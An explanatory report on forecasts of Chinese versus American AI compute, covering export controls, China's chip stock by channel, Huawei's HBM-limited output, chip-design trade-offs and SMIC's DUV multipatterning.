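# Compute-based forecasts of national AI capability, and how well they hold when chip bottlenecks can be worked around

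## What these forecasts claim and which chip inputs they rest on

Compute-based forecasts of national AI capability estimate how good a country's AI will be, and when, from the computing power ("compute") its developers can use. Specialised chips supply nearly all of that compute, so forecasters start by counting the advanced chips a country can make or buy. The best-known forecasts compare the United States with China, because the US government and its allies block sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them.

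These forecasts start from the premise that China lacks some input that foreign suppliers control. On this reasoning, Chinese firms make or buy fewer or weaker chips, so China has less compute and its AI is less capable or reaches a given capability later. US policy follows the same logic. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule on which the present controls build, that chips with smaller features work faster and more efficiently. The bureau aimed to limit China's ability to obtain such chips, or to develop AI with them, for military and surveillance purposes.

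Each step from chip inputs to national AI capability is an assumption that may fail. A chipmaker may find a workaround, meaning a change of design, process or method that yields AI compute without the missing input. A data-centre builder may connect more of the weaker chips. Researchers may learn to train an equally good model with less compute, or a government may put most of the country's chips into one project. Smuggling also breaks the chain, but it isn't a workaround because it brings in the blocked input itself.

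### How an AI chip is made and who controls the inputs

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines project patterns of light onto the wafer, layer by layer, and other tools etch the patterns and deposit material on them. The factory then cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm), and newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the N3P node of Taiwan's TSMC at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best node that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has in mass production reaches 113 million.

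Much of that difference comes from the light the machines use to print chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, print very fine features in one pass. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also print fine features if the factory splits one pattern into several exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares this to overlaying several coarse stencils to get one detailed picture. SMIC made 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible. Each extra exposure slows the factory down and adds a chance of error.

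An AI chip needs more than one die. The logic die does the arithmetic, and lithography limits its size to about 850 square millimetres. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. If the memory is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Thousands of tiny wires connect the memory to the logic die through an interposer, a slab of silicon underneath both. Joining these parts into one device is called advanced packaging. It also lets designers get past the size limit by placing several smaller logic dies, or chiplets, side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

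| Input | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | No purchases; a reported laboratory prototype |
| DUV lithography | ASML, ahead of Nikon and Canon | Many ASML machines in use; domestic tools at an early stage |
| Advanced logic manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, at 7 nm-class nodes |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |
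| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Domestic firms, with smaller packages |

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and can therefore deny to a country. It may not be the binding constraint, which is the input that limits output now, so that more of anything else adds nothing. EUV is the tightest chokepoint in the table, but Epoch AI finds that HBM, not lithography, limits the 2026 output of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. A forecaster who correctly says that China lacks EUV can therefore still misidentify what limits its chip production.

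### The controls, from 2018 to 2026

US rules grade chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of two counts a multiply-and-add as two operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that other AI chips are usually compared with, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000.

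- 2018–2019: The Netherlands licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and Washington began to press for a reversal. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch did not renew it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China.
- 7 October 2022: The United States restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips (600 gigabytes per second or more). It also restricted supplies to Chinese factories making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds: logic with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm and below, and flash memory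 of 128 layers or more.
- September 2023 to September 2024: The Dutch government brought ASML's better DUV machines under licence. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) records the last step, which moved two older models from American to Dutch licensing.
- October 2023, in force 17 November: Nvidia had slowed the links on its chips to make versions legal for China, the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip criteria, which ended those sales, and a companion rule covered more chipmaking tools.
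- 2 December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM and further tools, including some that foreign firms make with US technology. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM part.
- January and May 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
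- 15 January 2026: Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 (TPP below 21,000). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers.
- 19 November 2026: Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that rent significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 750 H100s.

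The MATCH Act, which US lawmakers introduced in April 2026, would also ban selling immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, to China and servicing those already there. It was still a bill in late November, when EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported Dutch resistance to it.

Only the denial of EUV has stayed in place throughout, while the chip rules have been both tightened and loosened substantially. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the best Nvidia chip sold in the United States with the best one Nvidia may export to China. Under the January 2025 rules, the American chip had 23.6 times the TPP. After Washington agreed to H200 sales, the ratio was 3.54. These ratios compare single chips and assume that the controls work and that nobody else makes a comparable chip. Still, if a forecast had treated the early 2025 rules as fixed,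 one of its main inputs would have changed within a year, without any Chinese workaround.

### Two versions of the compute thesis

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the United States will win because it has more compute. The group also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It estimated that the United States held about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. Those shares give a compute ratio (the leader's compute divided by the follower's) of five, based on each country's total stock.

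The forecast delay is only a few months, despite the fivefold lead, because the authors think AI progress depends on the compute inside a single project, and American chips are scattered among rival companies. They assume that China gathers chips amounting to 10% of the world total into one national project, while the leading American company holds 15–20%. That company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

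The paper argues that China could not make up the difference in compute with talent, because researchers need compute to test ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, so having two to four times as many would matter little. The paper also argues that algorithmic secrets leak between companies and countries, which keeps either side from gaining a large lead in methods.

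The paper calls its assumptions conservative: weak enforcement of the controls, near-total and rapid pooling of chips in China, and hardly any pooling in the United States. None of these relaxes its assumption about lithography. The paper argues that TSMC's advantage rests on EUV, that catching up will take many years, and that China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the controls tighten. It also states that its whole argument depends on the decisive phase of AI development coming in 2027–2028, and agrees that China will be in a strong position if that phase comes in the 2030s instead.

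Lennart Heim reaches a similar view of American strength with a different argument. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that same year, but argued that this would matter less than people thought. A developer spends only a fraction of its compute on training its best model, so a country with far fewer chips can still train one such model. But it cannot run AI across its whole economy, support many leading companies or try as many ideas. Heim describes AI systems as "virtual employees" and says that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can employ proportionally more of them. (The shares in the accompanying chart, 77% and 12%, give a ratio nearer six.) The proportion holds only if both countries get equal work out of each chip. A country with more efficient models would have more "employees" than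 its share of the hardware suggests.

Heim's claim is about national totals, so a Chinese model that tops the benchmarks does not refute it. Harithas at CSIS argues that these totals don't matter if China can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. Harithas thinks China can do so for now, but that the approach will fail around 2030, when a single training run may need millions of chips.

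### The objection that controls build up China's own industry

Both versions rest on the assumption that the United States can limit the supply of chips to China for as long as it matters. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell dispute this in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Beijing had urged Chinese firms for decades to buy domestic chips and tools, with poor results because foreign products were better. The controls gave those firms their own reason to buy domestic products, because they feared losing access to foreign ones. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and has reached 40% for etching and thin-film deposition tools.

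These figures show that Chinese buyers have switched suppliers, but they are weaker evidence that China is approaching the frontier. The domestic share rises whenever imports fall, even if domestic output doesn't grow, and the CSIS analysis says the gains in chipmaking tools probably come from factories making older kinds of chip. It also acknowledges that the controls have, in the near term, kept China from producing chips beyond the 7 nm node.

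A Chinese company, Aishengna, has launched its own immersion DUV lithography machine. In a report carried by Euronext, the researcher Sanne van der Lugt said that export controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". The machine still needs improvement, and chipmakers with a free choice would avoid it because it lowers productivity and makes chips more expensive, but Chinese chipmakers no longer have that choice. Del Sozzo and colleagues draw a parallel with Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to stop rival industries abroad from acquiring it.

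The disagreement is largely about timing. The AI Futures Project also expects China to build its own supply chain eventually, but bets that the decisive years will come first. Each year that they don't arrive strengthens the objection.

### What it means for a forecast to be robust

A conclusion is robust here if it still holds when someone works around the constraint that the forecaster assumed was binding. Suppose, starting from the AI Futures Project's compute shares, that a workaround doubled China's compute and left America's unchanged. The ratio of total American to Chinese compute would fall from 5 to 2.5, which would weaken Heim's claim about the wider economy but not overturn it. However, the Chinese national project would have at least as much compute as the largest American one, so the forecast of a three-to-six-month lag would lose its basis.

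A forecast's compute figure, capability lag and policy conclusion can each be robust even if the others are not. The compute figure is robust if the estimate of China's chips barely changes when the assumed constraint is removed. This can happen for reasons the forecaster never gave. For example, if SMIC found a cheap substitute for EUV, a shortage of HBM might still keep Huawei's output at its current level.

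The capability lag is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same capability. A forecaster may count the chips correctly and still get the lag wrong if Chinese developers learn to do more with each chip, or if fewer developers hold the chips.

A policy conclusion is robust if the same action remains the best one after the workaround. Heim's support for export controls does not depend on a lag between the best models, so evidence that the lag has vanished does not undermine it. The localization argument could weaken it even if Heim's compute figures are correct, because a control that limits China's compute this year may also lead to investment in the industry that replaces the missing imports.

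## How analysts estimate a country's AI compute

Nobody has published a full count of the AI chips that Chinese developers use, so analysts estimate how much compute comes through each channel and add up the results:

National compute = domestic chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips made abroad through front companies + rented foreign data centres

Analysts usually express every term in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak arithmetic speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, reaches 50.5% of the H100's speed, so a million of them count as 505,000 H100e. The unit ignores memory, software and the links between chips. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but fast memory. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet it is arguably better than an H100 at inference, the work of running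 a trained model.

The sum can describe either the compute a country gains in one year or its total stock. To estimate the stock, an analyst can add up several years of chip purchases and subtract the chips that have failed or been retired. Rentals can't be added up this way, because the country loses access to rented compute when the contract ends or a government forbids the rental.

The terms also overlap. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. Huawei built those dies into Ascend chips, which analysts often list as domestic. An analyst who does this and also adds the dies under "front companies" counts the same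 compute twice. Treating all past Ascend output as the work of Chinese factories also leads to overestimates of what those factories can do.

### A count of China's total stock

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to fill in the whole sum. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates:

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips, including Ascends with TSMC dies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
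| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Remote access to foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest part of China's AI compute to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. About 1.5 million Nvidia H20s supply nearly half of the legally imported compute. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the compute from domestic chips, and at least nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, supply the rest.

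The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four ranges' low ends to the sum of their high ends. This would be right if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the true 90% range is narrower.

ChinaTalk compares China's total with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers have sold 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) worldwide, which gives China about a seventh. This share depends heavily on how rented chips are counted. If chips rented abroad count as China's, the rest of the world has about six times China's compute. If they count toward the countries where they are located, the rest of the world has ten times as much.

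A companion article by Nick Corvino worked from demand, estimating how many chips Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. The minimum was 558,000 H100e, including a training cluster of about 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any time, which gives 2.8 million. ChinaTalk finds it encouraging that the two articles' estimates match, since the authors compared notes only after finishing. But the 20% comes from conversations and figures others had proposed. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million, so the demand estimate mainly confirms the order of magnitude.

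A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). This equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk's estimates for the three channels inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e.

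### The minimum rule for domestic chips

To forecast domestic production, analysts work forward from the supply of logic dies, HBM stacks and packaging capacity. The output is the smallest number of chips that any one of these inputs allows, less the packages that fail:

Chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the lines can assemble)

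The newsletter The Substrate used this rule in a forecast of the compute China would acquire in 2026. Its central figures were about 9.4 million logic dies, about 7 million HBM stacks and a packaging yield of 70%. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight stacks:

- Logic: 9.4 million ÷ 2 = 4.7 million chips
- Memory: 7 million ÷ 8 = 875,000 chips
- Output: 0.7 × 875,000 = about 610,000 chips

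Memory is the binding constraint by a wide margin. The 875,000 packages use 1.75 million logic dies, which leaves 7.65 million without memory. More lithography machines would only add to that surplus, and the estimate of logic dies could be five times too high without changing the number of packages.

An error in the memory estimate, by contrast, produces a proportional error in the output estimate. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. They thought this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, though using The Substrate's packaging yield lowers the figure to about 175,000. They also calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic dies.

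The Substrate ran the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result, and repeats this many times to get a range. The minimum has to be taken in each draw before averaging, because averaging the inputs first can give a higher answer. Suppose that logic and memory independently allow either 0.5 million or 1.5 million chips, with even odds. Each allows 1 million on average, but both are high only a quarter of the time, so average output is 0.75 million. An analyst who uses only central values will therefore overestimate production when two limits are close together, though here they are so far apart that it makes little difference.

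The Substrate forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 across all channels, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central figure is equal to about 800,000 H100e, at about 2.5 H100e per B300. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60% of the total and Ascends made in China about 25%. The remaining 15% would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through front companies. The total excludes rented compute.

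Ascend chips account for a quarter of the forecast total, or about 200,000 H100e. The central inputs suggest a larger share, since 610,000 910Cs would supply more than 450,000 H100e. The inputs are therefore more useful for identifying which limit is binding than for explaining the size of the forecast.

### What became of the H200 imports

The largest part of The Substrate's forecast, about 480,000 H200s, depended on political decisions. The US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May under its January 2026 licensing policy. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of the controls, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence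 covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

By then the obstacle was Chinese officials, who want companies to depend less on American technology and in particular to use Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, describes about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

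In mid-November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the US licence records public. They show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

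An analyst could therefore enter 900,000 chips under legal imports by counting licences, 600,000 or more by counting what has reached Hong Kong, or some tens of thousands by counting what mainland companies have received. Only the last figure describes compute that developers in mainland China can use today. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if Beijing released the Hong Kong stock, China would gain about 600,000 H100e at once. That is two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

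The size of the Hong Kong stock is uncertain because the estimate comes from two anonymous sources. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, which is far too little. Either Nvidia books most of the revenue from these chips in other quarters or the count is too high.

Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. A card just under the original American limit of 4,800 TPP would count as 0.3 H100e. If the RTX Pro 5500 comes close to that, the order would add up to about 900,000 H100e, roughly Huawei's yearly output. The cards may not all be delivered, but a count of only Nvidia's best-known AI chips would miss any that are.

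### Smuggled chips and rented compute

ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling in 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, so the estimate depends on how much smuggling investigators have found as well as how much there is.

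Prices give some indirect evidence of how much compute a country has. AsiaOne reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Demand has clearly outrun supply from all channels, but analysts can't tell from the price how many chips entered the country.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain term in ChinaTalk's sum. It covers data centres that Chinese companies have built abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and capacity they rent from American, European and other Asian providers. A cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest unknown. ChinaTalk then scales up the result to allow for undiscovered deals. Its figures imply that remote access adds 56% to the compute located in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, likewise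 found that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips in foreign data centres for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel to and from China. This objection seems weak, since a developer can train a model entirely inside one foreign data centre and needs to send little back until training ends. China's own rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

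Renting and smuggling can involve the same company. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The firm is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. An analyst who works from sales records and seizure reports may count a chip in both places if it has moved from a Malaysian data centre to mainland China.

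The US rule of 19 November 2026 could remove much of this term. Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to the combined compute of data centres that operate as one, so a provider can't stay below it by splitting a customer's compute across several sites. If the rule ended all remote access, ChinaTalk's total would fall by 36%, from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, with no change in the number of chips China makes or imports.

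### Epoch AI's model of Huawei and Nvidia

Epoch AI estimated one channel in more detail, Huawei's production in 2026, and included Nvidia's for comparison. The estimate starts from the memory available to Huawei, because different Ascend chips need different kinds of memory.

| Source of memory | Ascend chip | Units | H100e per unit | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory without HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
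| Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, two Chinese makers | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The units and the total come from Epoch AI. The value of 0.79 for the 910C is the one needed to reach that total. ChinaTalk's figures imply 0.77, which would lower the total by only 10,000.

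The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the American ban took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 included about 300,000 older 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or 6.1 million stacks in working chips. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei must have used 7.6 million stacks to make them. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 packages with eight stacks each, of which 280,000 will work at the same yield. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to this figure because smuggled HBM met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile unused.

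The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly supplied China. Epoch AI treats any revenue above their usual level as smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed. Without any smuggled HBM in either year, Huawei's output would fall by about 160,000 H100e, to roughly 720,000.

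For domestic HBM, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's HBM lines will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of that output and all of XMC's, which is a tenth the size. It also assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these two timing assumptions, the estimate for domestic HBM would be four times as large. Huawei could then build 960,000 950DTs instead of 240,000, and its total would be about 1.24 million H100e.

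The estimate of Nvidia's output comes from a similar calculation, which assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM and gives 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e. By these estimates, Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with on average between a sixth and a seventh of the computing power, so its total compute is 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

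Epoch AI supports its estimate by citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The report adds limited support, because the estimate's 750,000 950PRs also come from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than a calculation of supply. If Huawei falls short of its plans, both figures are too high.

The estimate also depends on the unit of measurement. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the total arithmetic speed of its chips would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026. Epoch AI also compared the two companies by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can feed data to the processors, and found a share of 1.4%.

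Much of Huawei's 2026 output will be hard to repeat, because chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM supply 43% of its compute and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

None of these percentages compares China's total compute with that of the United States. Huawei is one of several Chinese chip designers, though Epoch AI credits it with about 80% of domestic AI compute. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, including Chinese ones, and other American companies, such as Google, also design AI chips.

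### When designers can change the chip

The minimum rule is flawed because analysts who use it assume a single chip design, here one with eight HBM stacks, and calculate how many a company can build. Huawei's 950PR doesn't fit that assumption. Half of Huawei's units in 2026 contain no HBM, so the supply of HBM can't limit their number. Patel and colleagues considered chips with slower memory but left them out of their forecast because they judged them unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

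A more general calculation lets the company choose how many chips of each design to make:

Maximise Σ p_d · x_d, subject to Σ a_id · x_d ≤ S_i for every input i, with no x_d below zero

Both sums run over all the designs the company could make.

- d is a chip design, such as the 910C or the 950PR.
- x_d is the number of working chips of that design.
- p_d is the compute that one of them provides, for example in H100e.
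- i is an input, such as logic dies, HBM stacks or packaging capacity.
- a_id is the amount of input i that one working chip of design d uses up, including losses. A 910C has eight HBM stacks, but if only 80% of packages work, each working chip uses up ten.
- S_i is the total supply of input i.

With a single design, the conditions reduce to x ≤ S_i ÷ a_i for every input. The largest x that meets them all is the smallest of those ratios, which is the minimum rule. Adding a second design cannot lower the maximum, because the company can ignore it. For given supplies, the minimum rule's estimate of a company's potential output is therefore either correct or too low.

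By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 750,000 Ascends with HBM provide 430,000 × 0.79 + 320,000 × 0.505, or about 501,000 H100e, which is 2.2% of Nvidia's output. If every chip needed HBM, Huawei could produce no more than that. But the 950PR uses slower memory and suits the part of inference that depends least on memory bandwidth. Making 750,000 of them, at 0.505 H100e each, adds 379,000 H100e and brings the total to 880,000, or 3.8% of Nvidia's output. The workaround raises Huawei's output by three-quarters and cuts Nvidia's lead from 46 times to 26 times. Huawei still produces far less compute than Nvidia, but a forecaster who ignored the workaround would get the ratio wrong by a factor of 1.8.

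The same calculation gives the shadow price of each input, which is the amount by which the maximum rises if the company gets one more unit of it. If Huawei could make only 910Cs, an extra HBM stack would add a tenth of a chip, or 0.079 H100e, and a million stacks would add 79,000 H100e. An extra logic die would add nothing, since Huawei already has more dies than it can use. These values hold only until another input runs out.

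Once Huawei can build a chip without HBM, it can use spare logic dies, so more lithography capacity adds compute as long as there is enough packaging and slower memory. Extra lithography may therefore increase Huawei's total compute, even though it adds nothing for one chip design. The Substrate's 7.65 million leftover dies would be enough for 3.8 million two-die packages, five times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of 950PRs. Either China has far fewer spare dies than The Substrate thought, or something else limits the 950PR, such as packaging, memory supply or customer demand.

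The answer also depends on how p_d measures a chip's worth. The 950PR and the 950DT contain the same compute dies, so both count as 0.505 H100e, although the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast. If logic dies became the scarce input, putting HBM in an Ascend 950 would not raise the total in a model that maximised H100e. Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT because customers need fast memory for some of their work. To capture this, an analyst would have to set p_d separately for training and each kind of inference, using measured speeds, but Huawei has published few of those.

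Nvidia can change its designs too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is considering less memory for an upcoming flagship chip, the Rubin Ultra, because HBM is scarce and expensive for everyone. An analyst who assumes that Huawei can change its designs but Nvidia can't will underestimate the gap.

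## Making AI chips on older processes without EUV

SMIC prints logic dies for Huawei's AI chips on DUV machines using multipatterning, which forms a single chip layer in several rounds of printing and etching. A forecast of China's compute therefore depends on how much the extra rounds cost and how quickly that cost grows at finer nodes.

### How multipatterning works

Engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Physics limits the smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure:

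Smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the printing process but can't fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light with an aperture of 1.35, so the smallest pitch they can print in one exposure is about 72 nm. The limit for standard EUV machines (13.5 nm light, aperture 0.33) is about 20 nm. According to a SemiAnalysis teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the finest wires on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. No DUV machine can print wires that close together in one exposure.

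SMIC gets below the limit by using the sides of printed lines as a template. Ahmad and Wagner infer that it makes the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, from lines with a pitch of 128 nm:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines 128 nm apart.
2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of the lines with a thin film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the sides.
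4. The factory strips away the temporary lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each line, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
5. The walls serve as the new temporary lines, and the factory repeats steps 2 to 4 to reach 32 nm.
6. The factory etches this pattern into the silicon and uses further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

One round of coating and stripping can halve the pitch to about 36 nm, and a second can halve it again to about 18 nm. This fits what Ahmad and Wagner found on N+3, where wires with pitches of 38 and 40 nm appear to have had one round and those with a pitch of 32.5 nm appear to have had two. TSMC's N6 process has almost the same density as N+3, but its finest wires have a pitch of about 40 nm and need only one round.

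Extra exposures take up machine time. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). If a layer needs one exposure for the lines and two for the cuts, a machine can finish that layer on 110 wafers an hour. Each round of patterning also takes up time on deposition and etching tools.

Every exposure must also line up with the pattern already on the wafer. The same ASML machines align to within 2.5 nm. The total from independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so if a factory aligns each of four exposures to the one before, the last may be 5 nm off. That is 15% of N+3's finest pitch. A misplaced cut can break a wire or leave two wires joined.

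Small losses at each step also compound. If 20 extra steps each spoil 1% of the dies, 82% survive, and if each step spoils 2%, 67% survive. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Patel and colleagues called them poor in 2025 and attributed this to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies.

Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, acknowledges that multipatterning lengthens production and raises costs. Xie says in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) that the technique suits specialised batches better than mass-market consumer chips. AI chips sell for far more than phone chips, so their makers can bear a higher cost per wafer.

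### SMIC's nodes, from N+1 to N+3

TSMC had already shown that a factory can make 7 nm chips without EUV. It started 7 nm production in 2018, a year before commercial production with EUV began (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). It was unclear whether SMIC could do the same with less experience and restricted access to tools. The American threshold of 16 or 14 nm would have kept Chinese factories well short of 7 nm.

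SMIC was already shipping its first 7 nm chips that year, made on its N+1 process. More surprisingly, in late 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000s, a processor made on SMIC's N+2 process. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so SMIC needed a process that worked in volume. N+2 was still a step back for Huawei, whose previous flagship phone chip was made on TSMC's more advanced N5 process.

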